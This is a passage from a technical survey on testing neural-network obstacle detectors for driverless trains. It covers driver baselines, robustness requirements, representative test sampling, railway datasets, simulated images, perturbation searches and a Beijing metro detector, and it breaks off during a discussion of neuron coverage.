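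Average reaction times ranged from 1.14 seconds for a large, bright cube at 160 km/h to 15.73 seconds for a small, dull one at 40 km/h. Apparent size had the largest effect, with drivers taking about four times as long to notice the cubes that looked smallest as those that looked largest. Low contrast increased reaction times by 25%, and drivers reacted faster at higher speeds.

Reaction time has to be converted into distance before it is much use for assessing safety. With the slowest reaction, the train travelled 175 m before the horn sounded and had 625 m left, ten times what it needed to stop from 40 km/h at 1 m/s². With the fastest, 749 m remained, but stopping from 160 km/h at the same deceleration takes 988 m, so even an instant reaction at 800 m would have been too late.

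The results probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles in normal service, because these drivers knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view and did not have to decide whether each one was dangerous. Tagiew and Balaji, who released the measurements from these experiments, point out that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed entirely. The study therefore provides no human recall figure to compare with a detector's.

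In German field tests collected by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers first saw a person at a median of 240 m by day, or 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the distance was under 60 m with or without the jacket. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 240 m only from 79 km/h or less, so on faster lines drivers often cannot prevent a collision.

Accident records suggest the same, but the estimate depends heavily on what one counts. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of one European region in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%, and about 12% in all conditions. The 68 Serbian drivers surveyed by Rosić and colleagues reported 53 collisions with people and 255 near misses, which would suggest that 83% of dangerous encounters end without a collision. But many of the people in the near misses presumably got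 out of the way by themselves, and some of the counts were estimates. A company that wants to prove its detector equal to a driver must first say which of these figures it is using for the comparison.

Drivers also anticipate what people might do. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 33 train drivers 15 pictures and asked how dangerous each situation was and why. When talking about people, the drivers mentioned their mental states, such as whether they had noticed the train, more often than their location. An empty pram on the track led several to expect a distraught mother to come running after it. Because the drivers were explaining still pictures, the study does not show how many collisions such reasoning prevents. But a driver who brakes for a person still beside the track has more distance to stop in than a detector that reacts only once the person is on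 the rails.

### Equal averages, different failures

There is a good case for requiring a detector to be at least as good as a driver. Railways already accept the risk that comes with human drivers, EU law recognises the comparison, and Rosić and colleagues see no strong argument for demanding more. A much stricter target could also keep out of service a detector that would have saved lives.

The objection is that networks fail on inputs that no driver would misread. Besides the tiny alterations described earlier, Müller and Schmidt mention an image classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach. An average detection rate does not show such failures. In 1,000 encounters with a person, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog, a driver who sees 99% of people in clear weather and 60% in fog would find 951. A network that finds 95.1% in both conditions would also find 951, but it would miss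 44 people in clear weather, where the driver would miss nine.

The network's errors are also more likely to recur across trains, because every train with the same software may fail at the same poster or patch of shadow, while two drivers rarely overlook the same person for the same reason.

Requiring the detector to match the driver in every condition would prevent a good average from hiding poor performance in some conditions, but it might be too strict. Kageyama shows a camera and lidar together detecting a person 300 m away at night, at least five times the distance at which drivers in the German tests saw one. Such a detector could reduce deaths overall even if it did slightly worse than a driver by day. The principle that Rosić and colleagues recommend, "globally at least equivalent", appears to allow this trade-off. A sensible compromise is to allow it but set a minimum recall for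 each condition and a separate limit for perturbed images that a person can still read easily.

### Writing a testable robustness requirement

A usable robustness requirement specifies the perturbations, their strength, the permitted loss of recall and the distance at which that limit applies. Without these details, a tester cannot measure compliance with a requirement such as "The detector shall be robust to blur and adversarial attack". The values below are an example for a train that travels at 130 km/h, brakes at 1 m/s² and takes one second to apply its brakes.

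| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | A person at least 1 m tall, within 2.5 m of the track centre |
| Distance | The detector reports the person on the correct track by 690 m |
| Baseline | Recall of at least 99% in clear daylight |
| Natural perturbation | Sideways blur of up to 0.14 degrees |
| Permitted loss | 1 percentage point |
| Adversarial perturbation | Any change of up to 2/255 of full brightness per pixel, found by a search with access to the network's weights and 1,000 steps per image |
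| Permitted loss | 3 percentage points |
| False alarms | At most 10⁻⁴ unnecessary emergency brakings per hour, with or without natural perturbations |

Specifying blur in physical units keeps the test the same when the camera changes. The 0.14 degrees of blur equals five pixels at a focal length of 2,000 pixels, but about 17 with the longer lens. Each perturbation strength also needs a single definition. CRIS multiplies the required range by the visibility divided by 2,000 m, which gives 150 m when visibility is 300 m. A table in the same draft requires 500 m in that fog. One rule refers to meteorological visibility and the other to what the naked eye can see, but a supplier could still pass one and fail the other.

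The requirement must also specify how to count detections. Suppose a tester applies five strengths of blur to pictures of 100 people, and each strength makes the detector miss a different two people. Average recall falls by two percentage points, but the detector misses ten people at one strength or another. Average recall is suitable for weather if the tester weights each condition by how often the train encounters it. For attacks, the tester should count a person as detected only if the detector finds them under every change tried in the search, because an attacker will choose the one that works.

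The loss of detection performance permitted under natural perturbations has to fit within the overall limit on misses. If the detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 4% in fog, and fog covers 5% of running time, it misses 1.15% overall. Attacks have no such share of running time, so the project has to choose a fixed limit for the loss they cause and justify it.

These limits need to be set before anyone looks at the results. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 volunteers to rate a simulated detector out of 100. They gave it 36 when it missed hard-to-see people on the track close to the train and 82 when it missed people far away and clear of the track, although the instructions said the system could not judge danger. The ratings barely changed whether it missed people in three images out of ten or in all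 ten. The volunteers were not professional assessors, but the result is a reason to write down the danger zone and the longest acceptable delay instead of relying on an overall impression.

If a detector fails the requirement in fog, the operator can lower the speed. When fog cuts the reliable range from 652 to 500 m, a train braking at 1 m/s² can still stop from 114 km/h, ignoring any delay before braking. However, CRIS gives an indicative limit of 95 km/h for dense fog with a detection range of 250 m, and the same train needs 348 m to stop from that speed. Slowing down also depends on knowing that visibility is poor, and the train has no such warning of a printed adversarial sheet beside the track.

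## Choosing test images that represent the line

A recall of 99% measured on a set of test images applies to a railway line only if the images contain what the train will encounter there, in roughly the same proportions.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test images with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. Two railway testers could disagree in the same way if one photographed mostly track workers in orange jackets and the other mostly people in dark coats.

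A neural network will always fail on some images, and unlike ordinary software, it has no faulty line of code for a developer to repair. Wiesbrock therefore argues that its test result has to be a rate. The test set must then be complete, covering every kind of situation in the operational design domain (ODD), and representative, containing each kind in proportion to how often it occurs.

### From the ODD to a test image

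An ODD may be as short as "single track, up to 80 km/h, day and night, no dense fog". The method in *KI-LOK* turns such a description into test images in four steps.

The tester first writes an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur on the line, their properties and how they depend on each other. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Signals, stations and woods have positions along the track. Each property has a few classes, such as "short" and "long", which stand for ranges of real values. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case.

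A neural network may treat images that fit the same abstract test case differently. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) therefore requires only that each image has the same probability of failure. If a detector misses sitting people more often than standing people, the ontology needs separate classes for posture. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly refine a realistic ontology this far systematically, and recommends making it as fine as possible.

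In the second step, the tester gives each class a probability. Weather services can supply the frequency of rain and fog, and railway institutes can supply the mix of line types. Where statistics are missing, the project allows common-sense estimates, which someone then has to check against observations.

Dependencies are harder. It does not snow on hot days, fog is more likely in the morning than at noon, and high-speed lines have gentler curves. A table with the probability of every combination would be too large to maintain. The tester instead enters the overall share of each class and a rule $F$, which gives the value of one property that usually accompanies a value of another. A program then finds the joint distribution $p$ that minimises

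$$\sum_{a,b} d\big(b, F(a)\big)\,p(a,b)$$

while keeping every overall share fixed. Here $a$ might be the time of day, $b$ the temperature, and $d$ the distance between that temperature and the one the rule predicts. The result follows the rule as closely as the shares allow. Real weather follows such rules only loosely, so the tester can add noise, which moves some probability to neighbouring combinations.

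The program next draws abstract test cases at random from this distribution and fills in concrete values, for example replacing "fast" with 87 km/h. The tester then finds a real image that fits each case or renders one in a 3D simulation. *Test and training data generation for object recognition in the railway domain* (2023) describes the project's tool chain for rendering. The rendered images come with labels, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand.

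Wiesbrock and Großmann tried this kind of sampling on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians and had a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets with every class equally common gave a clearly different accuracy. Sets that matched the share of each class came closer to the reported figure, and modelling the dependencies as well brought the result closer still. However, they drew all the test images from the network's training dataset, so the experiment shows that good sampling can reproduce a developer's figure, but not that the figure will hold in service. The experiment also used no railway scenes.

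Nobody knows the true distribution of situations on an open line. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021), in *Testing ML-based Systems*, an early guide from the same project, say that developers have to choose examples by "best guess". Developers who use a probabilistic ontology still have to guess, but they write their guesses down where an assessor can challenge them. Wiesbrock's published example would need many additions before anyone could use it for approval. Its only moving objects are the train and some cars, which do not slow down as they approach a crossing, and it has no pedestrians.

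### How rare combinations disappear

Suppose a tester describes encounters with obstacles by three attributes, using these invented shares:

- **Weather:** clear 80%, rain 15%, fog 5%
- **Light:** day 60%, dusk 10%, dark 30%
- **Obstacle:** person 57%, road vehicle 42.7%, fallen rock or tree 0.3%

The obstacle shares are close to those in the Japanese accident records that Kageyama analysed. Fog occurs in 10% of encounters in the dark, 8% at dusk and 2% by day, which gives 5% overall. Obstacle type does not depend on weather or light. The table shows how often five of the 27 combinations would appear in a proportional sample.

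| Combination | Share | Expected in 1,000 images | Expected in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day, person | 28.4% | 284 | 2,839 |
| Fog, dark, person | 1.71% | 17 | 171 |
| Rain, dark, rock or tree | 0.0135% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Fog, dark, rock or tree | 0.009% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Fog, dusk, rock or tree | 0.0024% | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Even with 10,000 images, there is a 41% chance that none shows a rock or tree in dark fog. The tester would need 1.1 million images to expect 100 that do. Missing every rock and tree in the sample would lower a detector's recall by only 0.3 percentage points.

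The expected counts for the rarest combinations also depend heavily on how the model links conditions. If fog were equally likely at all hours, the expected number of images with a rock or tree in dark fog would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. If the tester entered the rule "fog goes with darkness" without noise, the program would put all the fog in the dark hours and the number would rise to 1.5. The noise setting alone can change the estimate by a factor of three, so the tester should base it on local weather records.

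A better approach is to draw a fixed number of images from each combination, say 200, which makes 5,400 in total. (The number actually needed depends on the failure rate the tester has to demonstrate.) The tester then calculates the recall $r_i$ for each combination $i$ and weights it by that combination's share $p_i$:

$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

If the detector finds 99% of people, 98% of vehicles and 60% of rocks and trees, the plain average is 85.7%, but the weighted recall is 98.5%. The weighted recall is the right figure for estimating how often the detector will miss something in service, but it hides the low recall for rocks and trees. The project should therefore set a minimum recall for each type of obstacle as well as for each condition.

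Wiesbrock makes the same point about groups of people. If a detector misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and both groups are equally common, it meets an average limit of about 10⁻⁸ even though its miss rate for people with dark skin is about twice that limit. The remedy is to test each group separately, holding the attribute that defines the group fixed and drawing the other attributes from their distribution within that group.

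Weighting can also correct an existing test set with the wrong mix of images, but only if it has some images of every combination.

### The public datasets

Four public datasets are the usual starting points for railway work: RailSem19, OSDaR23 (2023), RailGoerl24 and the 2026 benchmark RAIL-BENCH. The table combines figures from Bätz et al. and Tagiew et al.

| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Labels |
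|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images from 530 videos | Colour camera | Rails; every pixel in 20 classes; boxes for only a few other objects |
| *OSDaR23* | 1,534 time steps in 45 sequences | Six colour and three infrared cameras, lidar, radar | 20 classes, including people, vehicles and rails |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images from 61 videos | Colour camera, plus a separate laser scan of part of the site | 33,556 boxes around people |
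| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images for objects and rails, 740 for vegetation | Colour cameras | Seven object classes, rails, two kinds of vegetation |

Dataset sizes can be misleading. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) lists 8,500 scenes for RailSem19, 45 for OSDaR23 and about 12,200 for RailGoerl24, but these are counts of images, sequences and video frames respectively. OSDaR23 contains only about 154 seconds of recording, during which the train travelled about 426 metres. A newer German dataset, described in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026), has 88 minutes of labelled sensor data, but researchers have to request it from the infrastructure company DB InfraGO.

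RailSem19 is the most varied of the three older sets. Its labels are better suited to testing track segmentation than obstacle detection, because correctly detecting an unlabelled person would be counted as a false alarm.

RailGoerl24 contains staged dangers that ordinary recordings lack, such as a person lying on the track, an adult with a child, and someone in a kangaroo costume. Tagiew and colleagues recorded everything on one day at one test centre, with no night scenes. For safety, the train always moved away from the actors, so the videos don't show a normal approach. The camera's wide lens makes distant people small. Ignoring lens distortion, its 85.7-degree view across 1,920 pixels implies a focal length of about 1,035 pixels, so a 1.7 m person at 300 m would be about 6 pixels tall.

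RAIL-BENCH is the first of these with a common test procedure. It splits the 2,500 images into 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, with no geographical overlap between the sets, and keeps the correct answers for the test images secret. Its designers picked the images by hand to maximise variety and took more from complex scenes. This selection helps find weaknesses, but a RAIL-BENCH score does not estimate performance on any particular line.

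The table below gives baseline scores out of 100 for two standard object detectors, each before and after further training on RAIL-BENCH. The first three columns show mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the last shows AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11L, everyday photos only | 20.4 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 45.4 |
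| YOLO11L, with railway training | 35.1 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 58.7 |
| DINO-DETR, everyday photos only | 21.6 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 54.5 |
| DINO-DETR, with railway training | 39.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 71.2 |

The mAP columns overstate the benefit of railway training because the everyday photos had no labels for two of the seven classes, signal poles and catenary poles. The column for people is a fairer comparison and still shows a clear gain.

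The difficulty levels matter more for safety. "Easy" objects have boxes of at least 2,500 pixels and "moderate" ones at least 900, with limits on how much of the object is hidden. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.4 m wide is easy only within about 33 m and moderate only within about 55 m. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop in 55 m only from 38 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it must detect people more than 55 m away, who appear only in the hard category, where the best mAP is 20.8.

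The vegetation tests show that labels can hide a failure in the most important part of the image, the area between the rails. A network trained on RailSem19, which labels plants there as track, reached an IoU for low plants of 41.4% across whole images but only 0.1% between the rails. When trained on RAIL-BENCH instead, the same network scored 52.5% across whole images and 39.9% between the rails.

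None of the four datasets includes perturbed test images. Some of their images show bad weather, but they do not pair a clean image with a blurred, foggy or adversarial version of the same scene. Testers have to make these versions themselves to measure how much a perturbation reduces recall. In RAIL-BENCH, they can use the 500 validation images, whose correct answers are public, as long as the developer has not used them to tune the detector. The same caution applies to the other datasets. Europe's Rail's *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2026), for example, reports training a detector on OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24, so those training images cannot serve as an independent test of that detector.

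### Simulated and composited images

Recordings of normal service will never contain every dangerous event. *Data Factory*, a page from the German rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes combining recordings with simulated sensor data to cover the missing events. Developers can render the whole scene or paste an obstacle into a real photograph.

*SynRailObs* pastes obstacles onto background images, using 10,000 frames from online videos filmed from trains in five countries. The obstacles are people, animals, vehicles and rocks cut out of public photographs and AI-generated pictures, plus random shapes with random textures to represent unknown objects. A program finds the track, pastes an obstacle on it, scales the obstacle to suit its position, and adjusts its colours and lighting to match the background.

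The researchers trained detectors on these composites and tested them on real images from an 80-metre site in Chengdu. Without scaling, colour matching or random textures, mAP was 58.3. Colour matching alone raised it to 62.1, scaling alone to 60.2, and all three together to 63.7. The best detector's mAP fell from 74.2 for obstacles within 15 m to 48.1 at 60–75 m. It reached 68.6 on parcels, which were absent from training, but only 48.4 on branches. The researchers attribute the poor results in fog and darkness, described earlier, to a shortage of foggy and dark backgrounds online. They also claim that training on composites works about as well as training on real images, but they report no results for a detector trained on real images.

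*OSDaR-AR* (2026) points out that pasted objects have unrealistic appearance and scale, work only in single frames and lack reliable lidar data. It proposes using augmented reality to add virtual objects to real recordings. Pasted objects may also leave visible edges, and a detector trained on composites could learn to find those edges instead of the obstacles. It would then perform badly on the railway despite doing well on composited test images. Similarly, Tagiew and colleagues left the actors' faces unblurred in RailGoerl24 because a network might otherwise learn to look for blurred patches.

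The German Aerospace Center has published a concept for testing in a full simulation. Wild, Becker and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, start from the particular line on which the train will run:

1. A conventional train with a driver records the route with cameras, lidar and radar.
2. Software turns the recordings into a labelled 3D map of the track and its surroundings.
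3. Experts or software divide the route into situations, such as open track, stations and level crossings.
4. The testers add moving objects to create the dangers found in the hazard analysis, such as a car blocking a crossing.
5. They combine the results into a verdict for the whole line and identify its weak spots.

The simulator must also keep all sensors consistent, so that a car in the camera image appears in the same place in the lidar data. This is a plan with no test results yet, and it does not cover adversarial attacks.

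Unlike KI-LOK's random sampling, the fourth step guarantees that the detector is tested on each danger, however rare. The resulting failure rate is therefore not the rate to expect in normal service, but testers can weight the results by the probabilities from an ontology.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

A detector may find an obstacle in a simulated image and miss the same obstacle in reality, or the reverse. Better graphics address only some causes of this mismatch. Wild and colleagues cite experiments with German and American road maps in which differences in the surroundings, such as lane width, reduced detection performance more than a lack of visual realism did. This supports their plan to model the actual line instead of a generic railway.

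Testers can measure part of the gap by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. They should compare results scene by scene, because averages can match by coincidence. For example, a detector might find 188 of 200 people in both the real and the simulated images, a recall of 94%, but miss only two of the same people in both. The simulation would then have predicted only two of the 12 real misses.

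Testers have to repeat this comparison when the detector changes, since a retrained network may react to different details. They also have to include perturbed images, because a simulator could match reality well in clear weather but draw fog too evenly, making distant people easier or harder to see than they would be on the line.

Testers have no real images of the rarest dangers to compare with simulated ones. They can check simulated rocks against real rocks in daylight, and simulated night fog against real night fog on an empty track, but they have to assume that the simulation remains accurate when it combines the two. The safe.trAIn project did not resolve its own concern about synthetic data. If the network misses an obstacle in simulation, the result is still useful because testers can try to reproduce it at a test centre. A successful detection is weaker evidence, especially where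 nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

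## Testing with rain, fog, blur and other ordinary disturbances

Metamorphic testing is the usual method for testing a detector on perturbed versions of existing images. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the program's output is affected in the same way. For example, if an image already has a box drawn around a person, a moderate blur leaves the correct box where it was, while shifting the image ten pixels to the right moves the correct box by the same amount.

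### Reusing labelled images

ITPower worked on this method in *KI-LOK* because labelling images is expensive. Its engineers altered test images with blur, lighting changes, lens errors, and filters that remove either coarse or fine detail. These alterations don't change the labels, so applying 12 kinds of change at five strengths each to 500 labelled images produces 30,000 test images with no further labelling. The images still show only 500 scenes, so testing with them shows more about how the detector handles disturbances than about how it handles the variety of scenes along the line.

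The method partly addresses the oracle problem, the need for a known correct answer to each test. In 2021, Grossmann and colleagues judged that it did not yet scale well enough for comprehensive testing. Someone also has to decide how strong each change can be before the label stops making sense. In thick enough fog, nobody could find a person 300 m away in the picture. The train still has to stop for that person, but the camera's range causes the miss, not a lack of robustness in the network.

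Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, wrote such expectations as formal conditions and applied them to a rail inspection system made of several networks. Each condition $M_j$ compares the output for the original image $x$ with the output for the altered image $\tilde{x}$, and equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. One condition might require the same class, and another an IoU of at least 0.5 between the old box and the new one. The score for a network is the product

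$$S(x,\tilde{x}) = \prod_j M_j(x,\tilde{x})$$

so a single broken condition makes it 0. Their example for fog lets a detector lose some of its original detections but not report new objects. For an obstacle detector that is too lenient, unless the tester also lists which objects may disappear.

These conditions only compare the network's outputs with each other, so they need no labels and can be used on hours of unlabelled footage. However, they can't reveal errors that the network makes consistently. If a detector finds 188 of 200 people in the clean images and the same 188 in the blurred ones, it meets the conditions despite missing the same 12 people both times. ITPower's version starts from labelled images and would count those misses.

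To find which network in a chain is responsible for failures, Chowdhury and D'Souza also calculate the share of system failures in which each network broke its own conditions. Suppose a track network and an object network together produce 200 failures. The track network breaks a condition in 150 of them (75%) and the object network in 80 (40%), including 30 in which both do. The developer would probably start with the track network, though a high share shows only that its errors coincide with system failures.

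### Drawing fog at the right distance

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A standard approximation for the contrast $C$ of an object at distance $d$ is

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

where $C_0$ is its contrast in clear air and $V$ is the meteorological visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 300 m, an object keeps 61% of its contrast at 50 m, 22% at 150 m and 5% at 300 m. A simple image filter that lowers contrast evenly to 61% would leave a person at 300 m with 12 times the contrast that real fog would. The detector might pass a test that it would fail on the line.

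Drawing fog correctly requires the distance of every pixel, which a simulator has but a single photograph does not. Fraunhofer FOKUS describes its simulator, Perception-Lab, in its own *KI-LOK* report. Testers can set the time of day, cloud, rain, snow, lightning, wind, fog and dust, and the settings affect each other. Wind changes how the rain looks, thick cloud darkens the scene, and rain leaves puddles. Using the simulator, the researchers found that object detection and segmentation failed completely under particular lighting. They also found misread signals and detections of poles and lamps that were not there. The report describes these as individual defects and gives no failure rates.

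### A search for the worst combination

Testing one disturbance at a time will miss failures that occur only when several are combined. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) describes a method of searching for such combinations, developed at Siemens within the safe.trAIn project. Siemens Mobility's final report on the project lists the method among 20 metrics for evaluating AI functions.

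The team tested a U-net, a common type of segmentation network, which marked the track in the 8,500 images of RailSem19. They could choose from 12 perturbations, including rain, snow, fog, blur, noise and geometric changes such as zoom. Most have several adjustable parameters. Rain, for example, has six: opacity, drop size, density, blur, angle and speed.

The method has three steps:

1. **Limit the strength.** For each parameter separately, the team tried a range of values on the whole dataset and took as the maximum the value that lowered average IoU by about 1%. Without such limits, the search could simply turn the contrast down to zero.
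2. **Group similar images.** A second, pretrained network turned each image into a list of 1,700 numbers describing its content. The team compressed these to ten and sorted the images into 30 clusters, such as snow, bridges and night scenes.
3. **Search each cluster.** An optimiser picked six of the 12 perturbations, put them in order and set their parameters, looking for the chain that did the most damage across the cluster.

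The damage is the average loss of IoU:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{y}, y) - \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{y}_\theta, y_\theta)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $y$ the correct mask for image $x$, and $\hat{y}$ the network's output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the whole chain with its order and parameters, and marks the mask and output after perturbation. The correct mask changes only if the chain moves or stretches the image. (The published formula has $y$ in place of $y_\theta$. Taken literally, it would count every shift of the image as an error by the network, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

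Choosing six of 12 perturbations in order gives 665,280 possible chains, not counting their parameter settings. Perturbations such as rain are generally not differentiable, so the optimiser could not follow a gradient and used differential evolution instead. This method maintains a population of candidate chains, combines them into new ones and keeps those that degrade the network's performance more. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a network whose internals the tester cannot see.

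Each cluster got 5,000 iterations. For 300 images, this took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. At the same speed, all 30 clusters would take about 25 days.

The table shows the most and least affected clusters. An asterisk means the team switched off brightness changes, because darkening these images would have caused trivial failures.

| Cluster | Images | Average loss of IoU |
|---|---|---|
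| Night and tunnels* | 309 | 0.65 |
| Brown soil, with windscreen wiper* | 92 | 0.46 |
| Snow, with windscreen wiper | 97 | 0.44 |
| City streets | 631 | 0.42 |
| Window, with windscreen wiper* | 210 | 0.42 |
| Cloudy evenings* | 195 | 0.34 |
| Rails on gravel, with trees | 444 | 0.08 |
| Grass, with windscreen wiper | 104 | 0.08 |

Half of the 30 clusters lost 0.16 or less. Otte and colleagues conclude that the network is less robust on dark images, complex city scenes and images with wipers. The evidence on wipers is mixed, because the cluster showing grass with a wiper was among the easiest, and the one showing suburbs with a wiper lost only 0.16. A wiper may reduce robustness mainly when the track behind it is already hard to see.

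Blur appeared in the chain for every cluster, always near the beginning. Snow tended to come late, probably because later perturbations would have weakened its effect. Fog appeared in the chains for only three clusters.

### Why harmless changes combine into a failure

A network can absorb some loss of information before its answer changes. Several disturbances can use up that reserve together even if none of them does so alone. Suppose a rail is two pixels wide and 40 brightness levels lighter than the stones around it, and the network finds it as long as the contrast is at least 1.5 times the noise. These invented numbers show what happens:

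| Disturbance | Contrast | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Blur over five pixels | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Fog that halves the contrast | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Stronger sensor noise | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Blur and fog | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Blur and noise | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Fog and noise | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Only all three disturbances together hide the rail, so a tester who tried each one alone and then every pair would have found nothing wrong. Otte and colleagues object to pairwise testing because it leaves many configurations untried.

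The order of blur and noise also matters. In the table, the noise comes after the blur, as it does when an out-of-focus lens blurs the image and the sensor then adds noise. If software adds the noise first, the blur averages it down to about 3.6 levels. The ratio is then 2.2, and the network finds the rail.

The 1% limit also allows some larger losses. It applies to each parameter separately, so a rain effect with all six parameters near their limits can cause a loss of more than 1%. The limit is also an average over the whole dataset, and night and tunnel scenes make up less than 4% of it, so a setting that caused a loss of 0.27 on those scenes and none elsewhere would still pass. Part of the 0.65 loss may therefore come from individual parameter changes that were already harmful at night.

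### How much the Siemens result says about a train

The search is convincing evidence that this network had weak spots that an average score would hide, but how dangerous they would be on a train is less clear.

The developers had trained the network on the same dataset that the team used for the search, so the search started from scenes familiar to the network. Its margin against disturbances could be smaller on a new line.

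The target was the track, not obstacles, and an IoU for the whole track gives little weight to the distant part. On straight, level track, the number of track pixels beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 10 m ahead of the camera, 8% of its pixels lie beyond 35 m and only 1% beyond 100 m. A loss of 0.08 could mean slightly ragged edges everywhere or the disappearance of all track beyond 35 m. Even a change within the 1% limit could mean that all track beyond 100 m has disappeared, and a fast train needs that part most. Measuring the loss separately for each range of distance would show where it occurred.

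The team also averaged IoU over three cut-offs, counting a pixel as track if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.99. This guards against badly calibrated probabilities, but the average can fall either because the network misses track or because it detects the same track with lower probabilities. If every track pixel fell from above 0.99 to 0.6, the loss in average IoU could reach 0.67 even though the mask at the usual cut-off of 0.5 stayed the same.

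Some of the chains are physically unrealistic. The chain for snow with a wiper applied blur, noise, geometric distortion, zoom, rain and padding (an added border), in that order. Real rain falls in front of the lens, so the camera's blur and noise affect the drops too, but this chain adds the rain afterwards and leaves it sharp. The paper reports no check on whether people could still see the track in the finished images. A tester could apply scene effects first, then lens effects, then sensor effects, and ask human viewers to reject images they cannot interpret.

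The paper also does not report how much damage randomly chosen chains would have done with the same computing time, so it is unclear how much the optimiser contributed. The approach is still suitable for finding weaknesses, and Otte and colleagues suggest adding perturbed images from the worst clusters to the training data. After retraining, the tester has to run the search again, because the network has now been trained on images perturbed by the old chains.

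### A metro detector in Beijing

Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University tested a complete obstacle detector, the Intelligent Train Eye, in *Deep Learning-Based Train Obstacle Detection Technology* (2025). It combines cameras with long and short lenses, lidar and radar. It is a backup for metro trains whose signalling has failed. Without it, these trains would have to stop or stay below 25 km/h. It is meant to provide protection at SIL 2 and keep trains about three minutes apart.

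The detector has two modes. In the more advanced one, it has access to its position on a detailed map. The researchers tested this mode without examining its internal workings, using eight scenarios in which the obstacle was another train. The table gives the range they specified for each scenario and the highest speed from which a train braking at 1 m/s² could stop within that range, ignoring any delay.

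| Track | Detection range | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, or with a switch | 30–300 m | 88 km/h |
| Ramp | 30–100 m | 51 km/h |
| Curve | 30–70 m | 43 km/h |

The detector reported the other train within these ranges, and in the switch, curve and ramp tests it located the train to within 1 m. In the switch tests, one train stood on each branch. The detector reported both during the approach and dropped the irrelevant one only after its own train had entered the switch. Until then, it could not tell which track its train would take, which is the problem Laurent's ego-path network addresses. All eight scenarios used a train-sized obstacle, so they provide little evidence of how well the detector would detect a person.

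The simpler mode has no position data and relies on radar points and YOLOv5s, a small, fast neural network that detects objects. The researchers tested this network with photographs taken from the front of trains. They then expanded the test set by about 10% with images altered to show motion blur, rain, snow, fog and other bad weather.

On the expanded set, the network reached an mAP of 0.991 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 0.764 averaged over that threshold and stricter ones. By the second measure, it scored 0.861 for large objects, 0.695 for medium ones and 0.421 for small ones, defined as those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, a standing person is "small" beyond about 52 m. The Beijing system's long lens would increase that distance, but the network would still be weakest on the objects that a train needs to detect early.

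These scores do not show how much the weather reduced detection, because the researchers mixed altered and unaltered images. If the added images were all altered, they made up about 9% of the set. A detector that found 99% of objects in ordinary images and only half of those in altered ones would still find 94.5% overall. The high score at the lenient threshold rules out a drop that large, because even if every missed object had been in an altered image, the network would have found roughly nine out of ten objects in those images. But the researchers do not state how strong the rain and fog were, so the result may reflect mild weather.

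The detector's main weakness was with large objects "outside" curves. The wording does not make clear whether the detector missed obstacles or raised alarms about things beside the track, which are very different errors for a safety case. The researchers propose better sensor placement and more training images from curves.

The researchers could not run some of the extreme scenarios on the real system because the necessary weather did not occur, and they plan to simulate those conditions indoors. This is a common problem in field testing, since dense fog may not occur on a day when the track is free. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that the detector's basic functions work in ordinary conditions than that the detector is robust to weather. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data are commercially confidential.

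The introduction cites the fragility of neural networks under small perturbations as a reason for testing. The study nevertheless reports no adversarial test.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

The Beijing researchers also examined neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests exercises. In the simplest version, a unit counts as covered once at least one test image pushes its output above a threshold. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software testing.

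The researchers used several finer versions. The main one, k-multisection coverage, starts from the range between the lowest and highest output that each unit usually produces. The tester divides this range into $k$ equal sections and counts how many of them the test images reach:

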